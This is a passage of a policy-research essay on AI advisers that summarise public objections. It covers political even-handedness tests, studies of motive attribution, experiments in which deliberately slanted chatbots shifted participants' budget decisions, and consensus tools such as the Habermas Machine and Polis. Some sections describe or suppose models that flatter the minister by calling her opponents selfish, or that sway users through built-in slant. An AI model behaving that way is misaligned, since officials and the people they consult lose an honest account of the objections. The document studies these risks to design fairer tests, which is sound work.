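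The choice of label can change how an official interprets an objection. A convenience store worker wrote that shops should not have to display a minimum number of each product at all times, because fresh food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but an official who read the first might conclude that shops were protecting their profits, while one who read the second might realise that a rule meant to get fresh food to poor families could lead shops to throw it away.

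Najera and colleagues therefore suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. For this rule, people would have had to read about 70 per cent of the comments, even with the experts' list. An agency with less time could start with the 12 per cent that the models put into three or four different categories, but it would miss any argument that every model overlooked in the same way.

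## Experiments on political slant in AI models and its effect on decisions

People readily think badly of their opponents' motives, so officials may easily suspect that shopkeepers who object to a rule are only protecting their profits. An AI policy adviser could correct this habit, reproduce it, or attribute bad motives to whoever disagrees with the minister. Researchers have measured the political slant of language models and shown that slanted models can change people's decisions. They do not appear to have tested directly what motives models attribute to people who oppose a policy.

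### How people explain their opponents' motives

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked Americans, Israelis and Palestinians why groups in conflict behave as they do. In the first of five studies, 285 Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the other one. They thought their own party was driven more by love of its own side than by hatred of its opponents, and that the other party was driven more by hatred than by love. Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern when they explained why people on each side supported violence.

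| Who answered | Whose motives they rated | Love of own side | Hatred of other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Americans | Other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Americans, not paid for accuracy | Other party | 3.89 | 5.27 |
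| Americans, paid for accuracy | Other party | 4.70 | 4.35 |

The last two rows come from the fifth study, in which the researchers offered some of the 331 Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. Those offered money attributed slightly more love than hatred to their opponents and were a little more optimistic that the parties could resolve their differences. This suggests that people can describe their opponents more kindly when they have a reason to try, though some may have guessed which answer the researchers would reward.

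The practical effects are less certain. In a study of 498 Israelis, those who attributed more hatred to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate or to vote for a peace deal. But the correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.15), and they don't show which attitude came first. In the study with payments, people's view of the other party's motives had almost no connection to their willingness to negotiate with it.

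A later paper, *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that people who felt more threatened by the other group rated its motives more negatively, but not their own group's. A minister might therefore judge critics of her main policy more harshly once that policy is in danger.

None of these studies involved officials, and hatred is a more serious charge than self-interest. Still, an official who has spent two years on a 20 mph limit could plausibly do something similar. He might attribute the campaigners' support to concern for children and the florist's opposition to her delivery costs, although she also objects on principle.

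### Models and the whistleblower

The closest experiments on AI concern whistleblowers. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested five models on a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The study compared the models' ratings of the doctor with ratings from 867 people.

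The models and the people broadly agreed about which choices reflected well on the doctor, but the models rated his motives more favorably. On a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher on average than people did, his self-interest 0.91 points lower, and his wish to harm his colleague 1.07 points lower. Wu and Shi (2026) found in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also judged a doctor who reported the fraud more favorably than people did.

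Wu and Shi then asked a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, to explain in its own words why an insurance employee had reported his colleagues for misleading customers, or had kept quiet about it. Depending on what the employee did, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues or get back at them, compared with at most 1 per cent of the model's answers. When they added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent, while a sentence about him moving an armchair had little effect.

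The model was less generous to an employee who kept quiet, and all its answers about that employee mentioned self-interest, compared with 81 per cent of people's. It may therefore give the benefit of the doubt mainly to people who do what most readers would approve of, which would not help someone who opposes a popular policy.

Wu and Shi checked whether the model had detected bad motives in the whistleblower but had learned in training not to mention them. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that test for a motive in the numbers a model computes before it answers. The probes found little malice or self-interest in the whistleblower, and the model's own ratings of both were about as low. Its ratings of his sense of duty and concern for others were higher than the probes' readings. So the model seems to have exaggerated his virtues but not to have concealed any suspicion of him.

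If models treat policy opponents in the same way, their judgments will depend heavily on what else is in the file. A model that has only the florist's letter might describe her motives kindly. If an official's note adds that she owns three shops on the street and once stood for the opposition party, the model might explain her letter by those facts, even though her argument is the same. A charitable model could also make the opposite error and take a car park company's concern for privacy at face value because nobody had told it who paid for the leaflets. These are guesses, because many people admire whistleblowers but may not admire someone who objects to a speed limit.

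### What the even-handedness tests score

AI companies test their models for political slant, mainly by checking how they respond to users with different politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair take opposite sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. An AI grader scores the responses for three things:

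- even-handedness, meaning that both users get help of similar depth, with evidence of similar strength;
- opposing perspectives, meaning that a response acknowledges the other side of the argument;
- refusals to help.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 scored 66. The models scored much lower for acknowledging opposing perspectives, which Claude Opus 4.1 did in 46 per cent of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. A model can therefore score highly for even-handedness and still leave out the other side in most of its responses.

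The choice of grader had a modest effect. GPT-5 agreed with Anthropic's grader about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while people doing a similar job agreed 85 per cent of the time. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A policy brief would have the same fault if it politely acknowledged an opponent's views without addressing them.

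Even-handedness scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 per cent without any special instructions, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. The gain came from more even-handed responses to requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of a position. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99 per cent for its Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site ran its own small test of two of these models and judged them even-handed on at least 34 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts.

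OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The wording ranges from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A grader checks whether the model dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, expresses political opinions of its own, covers one side more fully than the other, or refuses to answer without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 at worst, and GPT-5 did about 30 per cent better. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

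One of the questions is "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?" A model could give conservatives' own reasons, such as respect for the law, or attribute their position to prejudice. OpenAI doesn't score this distinction separately. The rule against dismissing a view covers the user's view, and this user is probably not a conservative. The rule about uneven coverage might apply to an answer that mentioned only prejudice, but not if the user had asked for a one-sided explanation.

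Using its own grader, OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any political bias. The figure is so low partly because most answers have nothing to do with politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9 per cent of 4.3 million conversations in public datasets. If about 4 per cent of ChatGPT's answers are political, OpenAI's estimate implies bias in fewer than one political answer in 400, which is still a low rate.

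A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects that slanted wording changes the question, so two unbiased answers might reasonably differ. It adds that presenting both sides has no merit when one side believes the earth is flat. Both points apply to policy advice. An adviser who gave equal space to the claim that no research supports a 20 mph limit would err in the opposite direction, by giving a false claim too much weight.

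Researchers outside the AI companies have mostly measured which side a model favours, and their results depend heavily on the task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before the Swedish election. All the models except Grok were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender.

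*Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test with a very different result for ChatGPT, which most often gave left-leaning arguments. The Post allowed only 30 words per answer, and 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to AInauten's news summary *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* A short limit leaves little room for a second side, but more than 90 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers still included both sides.

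An average can also hide slant on particular subjects. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), judges classified 80.8 per cent of GPT's responses as neutral, 12.8 per cent as liberal and 6.5 per cent as conservative. But the models took strong positions on some issues, which cancelled out in the average. A transport department therefore can't use a score averaged over abortion, guns and tax to judge how a model treats arguments about roads.

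### Why a balanced chatbot can write a one-sided brief

A model that argues equally well for either side of an issue, and is equally unkind about whoever disagrees, would do very well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness. Suppose one minister wants to introduce a 20 mph limit and asks why people oppose it, and another wants to abolish one and asks why people defend it. The model tells the first that her opponents are selfish drivers and the second that his are busybodies, and says that both groups have misread the figures. Both ministers get equally detailed help with equally good evidence, so the model is even-handed between them, but neither learns anything from the people who disagree. An agency that bought the model for its high score, perhaps to satisfy American rules on ideological neutrality, would not learn of this problem from the score.

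The measure of opposing perspectives is closer to what a minister needs, but a response can acknowledge an opposing view in a single clause. For example, the sentence "Although some residents have concerns about cost, the evidence supports the limit" mentions the other side without giving any of its reasons.

The wording of a request also affects the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, responded to politically contested terms. The choice of terms shifted every model's stance. It reversed the stance in 24 per cent of comparisons when the models chose from a list of answers, and in about 10 per cent when they wrote freely. Building a political premise into the request had a larger effect on average. A minister's brief usually contains both contested terms and a political premise. For example, "Help me deliver safer streets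 in the face of opposition from the motoring lobby" assumes that the plan will make streets safer and that its opponents are a lobby.

Many tests also use a different set-up from a government's. Anthropic's test gives the model one short request at a time and mostly covers American politics. The company's standards for political balance apply to its own chat service, and organisations that build their own tools on Claude can configure it differently. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two co-authors got many models to seem more neutral to users by slightly changing the prompt. A department's standing instructions could presumably have as much effect in the other direction.

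Ordinary users seldom ask a chatbot about its political views. Zu found that people making political requests wanted information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. Officials' requests are probably even more practical. A test of whether a model will say how it would vote therefore reveals little about the "lines to take" it would write for a minister facing hostile questions.

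A minister may reasonably ask an AI model for a speech that argues only her side, but the request doesn't show whether anyone has already weighed the objections. If nobody has, the speech may be the only account of them she reads.

### Do people follow slanted advice?

Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested how people respond to slanted advice in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). About 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political subjects. In another, each played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one.

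People who talked to a slanted chatbot tended to move towards its position in both tasks, even when it went against their own party. Knowing more about AI was weakly associated with moving somewhat less. The budget task resembles a real use of an AI policy adviser, since the chatbot influenced a spending decision as well as an opinion. But the people playing mayor were members of the public who didn't have to answer to voters, colleagues or a finance department. The researchers also gave the chatbots a strong slant on purpose, so the results don't measure how much effect an ordinary model has.

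Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied advice from algorithms before chatbots were common. Their paper *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people used a prediction to make imaginary decisions about teachers' contracts. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants trusted the algorithm more than the expert.

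The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested whether participants followed advice selectively. They were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched an ethnic stereotype, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment is the most relevant because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They did not follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them cautious. The Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the researchers had no comparable group from before the scandal.

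The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than it looks. The idea is still worth testing with advice about political opponents, since officials may feel less need to be careful about them. If the pattern that Waytz and colleagues found also holds in government offices, an official may already suspect that the people blocking his plan have bad motives. He might then question a brief only if it disagrees with him. Even a mildly slanted tool could then do harm without changing anyone's mind, by giving officials a respectable reason for what they already believed.

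### A test with matched briefs

Researchers could find out how models treat policy opponents by asking for several briefs on one policy and changing only which side the minister is on. The road charge from earlier would make a good subject, because people oppose it for several different reasons. The test might work like this:

1. The researchers write a file of letters, half for the charge and half against it. Each half includes disputes about facts, conflicts of value, material interests and distrust of the process.
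2. They add the same number of false claims to each half, along with one rent-seeker and documents that reveal its interest. The car park company could pay for the campaign against the charge, and a camera supplier could pay for the campaign in favour.
3. They give the file to a model and ask it to brief a minister who wants the charge. They then give it the same file and ask it to brief a minister who doesn't.
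4. They repeat this for a city that already has the charge, because a model might favour whatever is already in place.
5. They also ask for a brief without stating any goal, to see how much the goal changes the answer.

Each brief would get three scores, the first for the reasons it reports. The researchers know which reasons are in the file, so they can count how many appear in the brief. They could also ask people on each side whether the brief is fair to them. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that an answer on a controversial subject is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side approves. A brief approved by 80 per cent of the charge's supporters but only 40 per cent of its opponents would fail this test.

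Stray's rule doesn't work for the false claims and the rent-seekers, because the car park company would be unlikely to approve of a brief that revealed who paid for the leaflets. The researchers would need to count separately how many of these the brief identified.

The second score would be for motives. The researchers would count the letters that a brief attributes to selfishness, ignorance or emotion without evidence from the file. Suppose the results for selfishness were as follows. (The figures are invented.)

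| Letters | Minister wants the charge | Minister opposes the charge |
|---|---|---|
| For the charge | 5% | 35% |
| Against the charge | 45% | 15% |

The model has a slight political slant. It makes unsupported accusations against 30 per cent of the charge's opponents on average and 20 per cent of its supporters, a gap of 10 percentage points. But it has a much stronger tendency to side with the minister. It accuses 40 per cent of the people who disagree with the minister and 10 per cent of those who agree, a gap of 30 points. A test that compared only how the model treated each minister's opponents would show rates of 45 and 35 per cent, but would not show this tendency to side with the minister.

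The third score would be for the brief's advice, which can be to persuade objectors, compensate them or revise the plan. The shift workers have a claim to compensation, the residents who object to tracking have given a reason to use paper permits, and someone who wrongly believes the charge applies at weekends needs correct information. A brief that recommended a publicity campaign for all three groups would be treating them all as obstruction. The researchers should also check whether the model recommends revising the plan more readily when one side objects than when the other does.

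Civil servants should write some of the briefs from the same files, without help from AI. Waytz and colleagues' results suggest that people might do badly too, and a model that unfairly accused 20 per cent of a minister's opponents would be better than an official who unfairly accused 50 per cent. As far as possible, the researchers should conceal from the scorers who or what wrote each brief and what the minister wanted.

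Finally, the researchers could randomly assign the briefs to other officials and ask them to decide what to do about the charge. Some officials would read that the residents object to the city tracking their journeys, and others that the residents are anxious about change. If the first group chose paper permits more often, the researchers would know that the way a brief explains opposition can change the policy. They could also vary how confident the brief sounds, since officials might question a cautious account of the residents' motives but accept a confident one.

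## Trials of AI that sets out several positions

An official who wants to hear more than the minister's side could ask an AI tool for pluralistic advice, which sets out several reasonable positions and what each depends on. Governments sought such advice from people long before they had language models, and they found it easier to write down the other side's case than to get anyone to take it seriously.

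### Giving every option a champion

The American political scientist Alexander George studied how presidents had gone wrong in deciding whether to intervene in foreign conflicts. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, started from the fact that officials already disagree and proposed organising their disagreement into a balanced debate. In his system, which he called multiple advocacy, the president has three duties:

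- to make sure that every option worth considering has an advocate;
- to make up for differences in the resources that advocates need, such as staff and information;
- to look for faults in the process and correct them before they affect the decision.

George wanted the president's national security adviser to manage this process as its "custodian". He argued that the custodian should not also recommend policies, defend existing ones in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions, because each of these jobs gives the custodian a reason to want one side to win. British project guidance goes against this advice by making the manager who has to deliver a project accountable for engaging with its opponents.

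Thirty years later, in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), George and Eric Stern reviewed the evidence. They concluded that such practices had improved decisions and exposed avoidable errors, but were hard to evaluate because governments had used them unevenly. George was partly judging his own idea, and a president who welcomes open argument may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the improvement.

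Multiple advocacy also covers only people inside the government. The florist who objects to a 20 mph limit has nobody to argue her case unless a department takes it up. A junior official with no staff could use AI to prepare a thorough case for an option that nobody senior supports, but would still need a hearing. Moens stresses in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* that the president should hear advisers debate the options in person, and a written summary is a weaker substitute because nobody can interrupt it.

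### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A simpler method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whether or not they believe the argument. President Johnson's officials treated George Ball, a senior diplomat, as their devil's advocate on Vietnam, although he sincerely opposed the war. The war continued to grow, but James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that the arrangement suited everybody because Ball felt he had spoken up and his colleagues felt they had listened.

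Experiments suggest that assigned critics do less good than sincere ones. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option at first, while others contained a member who disagreed. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Groups that agreed tended to choose further reading that supported their favourite. A member who really disagreed reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had found in 2001 that sincere dissent also prompted more original thinking. A devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

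Users know that a chatbot told to attack a plan is playing devil's advocate. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI helped junior group members who disagreed with senior ones. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but the seniors often discounted messages they knew came from an AI. In another version, the AI paraphrased the juniors' private messages and posted them, which made the juniors feel the arguments were less their own. The paper also warns that dissenters may end up worse off if the group ignores the AI's interventions.

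A debate among several AI agents may exaggerate how much real people would agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) tested agents that started from the beliefs of real people, and found that they agreed more than the people had. The task involved reasoning, not politics, but a minister who watched such a debate might wrongly conclude that sensible people would come round to her view.

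AI can improve a dissenting argument, but it can't easily put the same pressure on an official as a colleague who believes it. An official could get more of that pressure by using AI to find the letters with the best objections and then inviting the people who wrote them to meet.

### Widening the choice

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished issue advocates from honest brokers of policy alternatives. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one option, while an honest broker widens or at least clarifies the choice so that the decision-maker can choose according to her own values. On speed limits, the advocate recommends 20 mph, and the broker explains the minister's options for dealing with dangerous streets and the drawbacks of each.

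Pielke didn't object to open advocacy, but he worried about stealth advocates, who claim only to report the science while steering the decision. A chatbot that writes "the evidence supports the limit" comes close to stealth advocacy, because evidence about casualties can't show how much delay is acceptable. He also recognised that people don't always need a broker. If a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so it is useful for an adviser just to tell them where it is heading.

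Advisers can appear to widen a minister's choice by adding options that nobody would pick. Henry Kissinger joked that officials would offer a president nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. A language model can produce any number of bad alternatives in seconds, so a long list of options is little evidence that the minister has a real choice. George's rule that each option needs a capable advocate is a good protection against this, since nobody competent would volunteer to argue for an obviously bad option.

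### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers have their own names for advice that reflects more than one view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Example |
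|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers the range of reasonable answers | Sets out the cases for many more car-free streets, for more with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a stated perspective | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if the user asks for that |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the public does | Favours expansion in half its answers, if half the public does |

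Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public regards as acceptable. It records disagreement, so it is the closest of the three to what a minister needs. A steerable model could write the best case for each option, one at a time. A distributional model would give a minister who asks one question a single view, most often a common one, so it is better suited to research on public opinion.

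A model that matches the public as a whole can also be badly wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 per cent of people prefer an option and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swapped the two groups would still correctly predict that half the public prefers the option. If the groups were drivers and people who walk to work, the minister relying on the model would compensate the wrong group.

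In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the range of opinion models cover. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60. For each question, participants wrote their own opinion, voted on other people's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions. An answer covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

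Participants held six views on gun control, for example. An answer that covered only two would score 2/6, or 0.33. But if about 61 per cent of participants held one of those two views and 5 per cent held the other, a score weighted by popularity would be 0.66. A brief could therefore get a fairly high weighted score while leaving out four of the six views.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69. The test is demanding, since a short answer may not have room for everything people want from it, and the models are now old. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models people judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views. That comparison included only seven models, but a plausible explanation is that a bland answer in the middle can seem neutral while leaving most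 people out.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's answers to open questions into separate claims and checked how many a model included. Models included fewer of these claims once the user had revealed a belief. A minister's office reveals one in nearly every request, which could narrow the answers it gets, so an official should ask for the range of positions before mentioning what the minister wants.

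### Will people accept an answer that includes their opponents?

A brief that covers every position is of little use if each side dismisses it as biased. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 7,434 Americans judged AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. The researchers took questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and had five models answer them normally. They also had GPT-5.4 write answers that took one side, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. Participants rated how much they approved of the answers, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

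| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People liked the balanced answers nearly as much as answers that agreed with them, so the usual objection that nobody wants to read the other side's case looks weak. The drop in approval was larger on some subjects, and conservatives' approval of the answers on abortion fell by 26 per cent.

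The balanced format allows only two sides. The shopkeeper who wants the council to rebuild a blind junction is neither for nor against a lower speed limit, and both sides could approve of an answer that left her out. Some participants also complained that the answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral questions. People who object to tracking cameras might make the same complaint about an answer that put a price on their privacy.

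### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built a system that looks for agreement instead. It named the system after Habermas, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round took about 15 minutes and worked like this:

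1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the best ones by treating the predictions as votes.
4. People rank these drafts, and the group gets the winner.
5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which people rank again before choosing between the old winner and the new one.

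People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, though they had some training and could earn a generous bonus. In about two-thirds of cases people preferred the revised statement to the original. The groups also became less divided, as the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a proposal grew by about eight percentage points. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediation seems to have made the difference. There were signs that a good human mediator had the same effect.

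The results for minorities are mixed. The researchers converted the opinions and statements into numbers and placed each on a line from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements revised after the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, which was more than the minority's share. However, people's opinions moved more towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

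A weight of 0.36 measures a statement's position but not the reasons it gives. A statement on speed limits could move towards the florist's position by adding "with flexibility for businesses" without mentioning that nobody had asked her. Outside readers compared the machine's statements with the human mediators' and found no significant difference in whether they included the minority's view.

DeepMind's groups were much smaller than a typical public consultation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that statements written to win approval from thousands of people might be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements in two further stages, so that people can check each stage. But if 50 of the 1,000 share an objection, most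 of them will be the only person in their group who holds it, and it could disappear from dozens of groups' statements before anyone notices that 50 people agree.

### A statement for every large enough group

Generative social choice deals with that problem by writing several statements. Sara Fish and colleagues introduced it in 2023, combining language models with the mathematics of voting. If 1,000 people have written about speed limits and the council wants five statements, each statement should represent 200 people. The software looks for a statement that 200 of them would all rate as highly as possible, assigns those people to it, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the rest.

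The method guarantees that if there is a statement that any 200 people would all rate at least 4 out of 5, at least one of those people will be assigned a statement that they rate at least 4. In general, the guarantee covers any group that contains at least the total number of people divided by the number of statements.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, since the other 199 could be unhappy. It weakens further if the model fails to find the best statement or predicts people's ratings incorrectly. In an early trial, 93 out of 100 Americans said that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. But the trial was about how chatbots should adapt to their users, which divides people less than many policies do.

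An official can work out in advance whom the guarantee protects. If 1,000 people respond and 20 of them have noticed that a new benefit form excludes anyone with epilepsy, the list would need 50 statements for the guarantee to protect those 20. If only one pharmacist has noticed, the guarantee offers no protection at any practical length. The method identifies agreement within groups and disagreement between them, so it is good at showing a minister that there are several large camps. The minister would need another way to find a rare but important fact.

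### Polis in Taiwan

Polis is an older tool that governments have used in real disputes. People write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's, but they can't reply, so it's hard to start a quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which appeal to all of them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this as mapping the shape of a disagreement instead of reducing it to one statement.

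In 2015 Taiwan's government and a group of volunteer programmers used Polis to consult people about Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Participants soon split into supporters and opponents of Uber. As they wrote new statements to win wider support, they found that both groups cared about safety, insurance and fair rules. The organisers took the points of agreement to a public meeting with Uber, the taxi associations and officials. The government later let licensed taxis take bookings by app without being painted yellow.

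Agreement on these points did not end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later in partnership with car rental companies, and taxi drivers kept protesting. The consultation had produced rules that many people could accept, but Uber and the taxi drivers still wanted different things.

Polis records disagreement, but officials can easily use it to look only for agreement. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, tools of this kind treat a statement as representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. This works well for finding a workable compromise but badly for finding out what taxi drivers would lose, because a statement about their losses will appeal mainly to taxi drivers. The groups also include only people who took part, and a driver on a long shift may not have had time.

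### Can a consensus bury opposition?

Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its purpose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overvalues agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions in private. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the machine's designers took convergence as evidence of success, and so decided in advance that democracy should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the philosopher Alessandro Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted people to organise their debates around reaching agreement.

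Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement. A statement beginning "We are divided over who should decide" could indeed win everybody's approval. But the system doesn't require such a statement. It ranks drafts by how much people will like them, so it includes a disagreement only if that makes the draft more popular.

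Suppose four residents want a 20 mph limit and the florist does not. The statement reads, "We support safer streets, with a sensible approach for local businesses." All five might endorse it. If the council then announces that residents have reached a consensus, it hides the florist's objection, though more politely than an official who called her selfish. She will also find it harder to complain because she approved the wording.

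She does have a chance to object before that happens, unlike people whose letters are merely summarised. The trials suggest that this chance matters, since the minority's views gained weight only after the criticisms. A council that skipped the criticism stage to save time would remove the main protection for people like her. A council could also ask the people who liked the statement least to write up any remaining objections, and publish these beside the statement, as courts publish dissenting judgments.

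The choice of questions also affects how much agreement a trial finds. DeepMind generated its questions with a language model and removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a government that did the same would exclude some of its most bitter disputes and then find more agreement than expected on the rest. Mouffe warns that every consensus leaves somebody out, and here the exclusion would happen before participants wrote anything.

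The objection is therefore correct about what a consensus statement can do, but it isn't a good reason to avoid such tools altogether. A council that has already decided to lower the limit could use such a tool to find exemptions that most people accept, though it should not use one to find out whether people want the lower limit.

### When one side has the facts wrong

An adviser who sets out every position has to decide how to handle those that rest on errors. The tests described above offer little help with this. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". By that definition, a false belief counts as reasonable if enough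 people hold it. Wu and Bodhwani are right to ask for evidence that a view is valid as well as evidence that a model has covered it.

Giving both sides equal space can mislead readers even when they also learn how many experts support each side. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler gave people these counts for various questions. Those who also read a comment from an expert on each side thought the experts were more divided than the counts showed. A minister who reads one paragraph for a claim and one against it may make the same mistake, even if the brief includes the weight of evidence.

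The best approach is to separate the factual claim from the rest of the objection. A driver might write, "No research shows that lower limits reduce casualties, and the state should leave careful drivers alone." The brief should say plainly that the first claim is false and cite the research. The second doesn't depend on it, so it belongs among the reasons against the limit. If the whole objection depends on a factual error, the person needs better information, and the brief should report how many people share the error. A widespread error may mean that the government has explained its plan badly.

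Many factual claims are neither settled nor plainly false. The florist wrote that the limit "won't save anyone". A 2018 study for the Department for Transport found that typical speeds fell by only about one mile per hour under 20 mph limits that relied mainly on signs, and it had too little evidence to conclude that casualties had fallen in residential areas. Wales later recorded substantially fewer casualties on its slower roads after changing its default limit. So she is probably wrong if drivers obey the limit, but she has a point if they ignore it. The brief should include this evidence and explain that the limit's effect depends on compliance.

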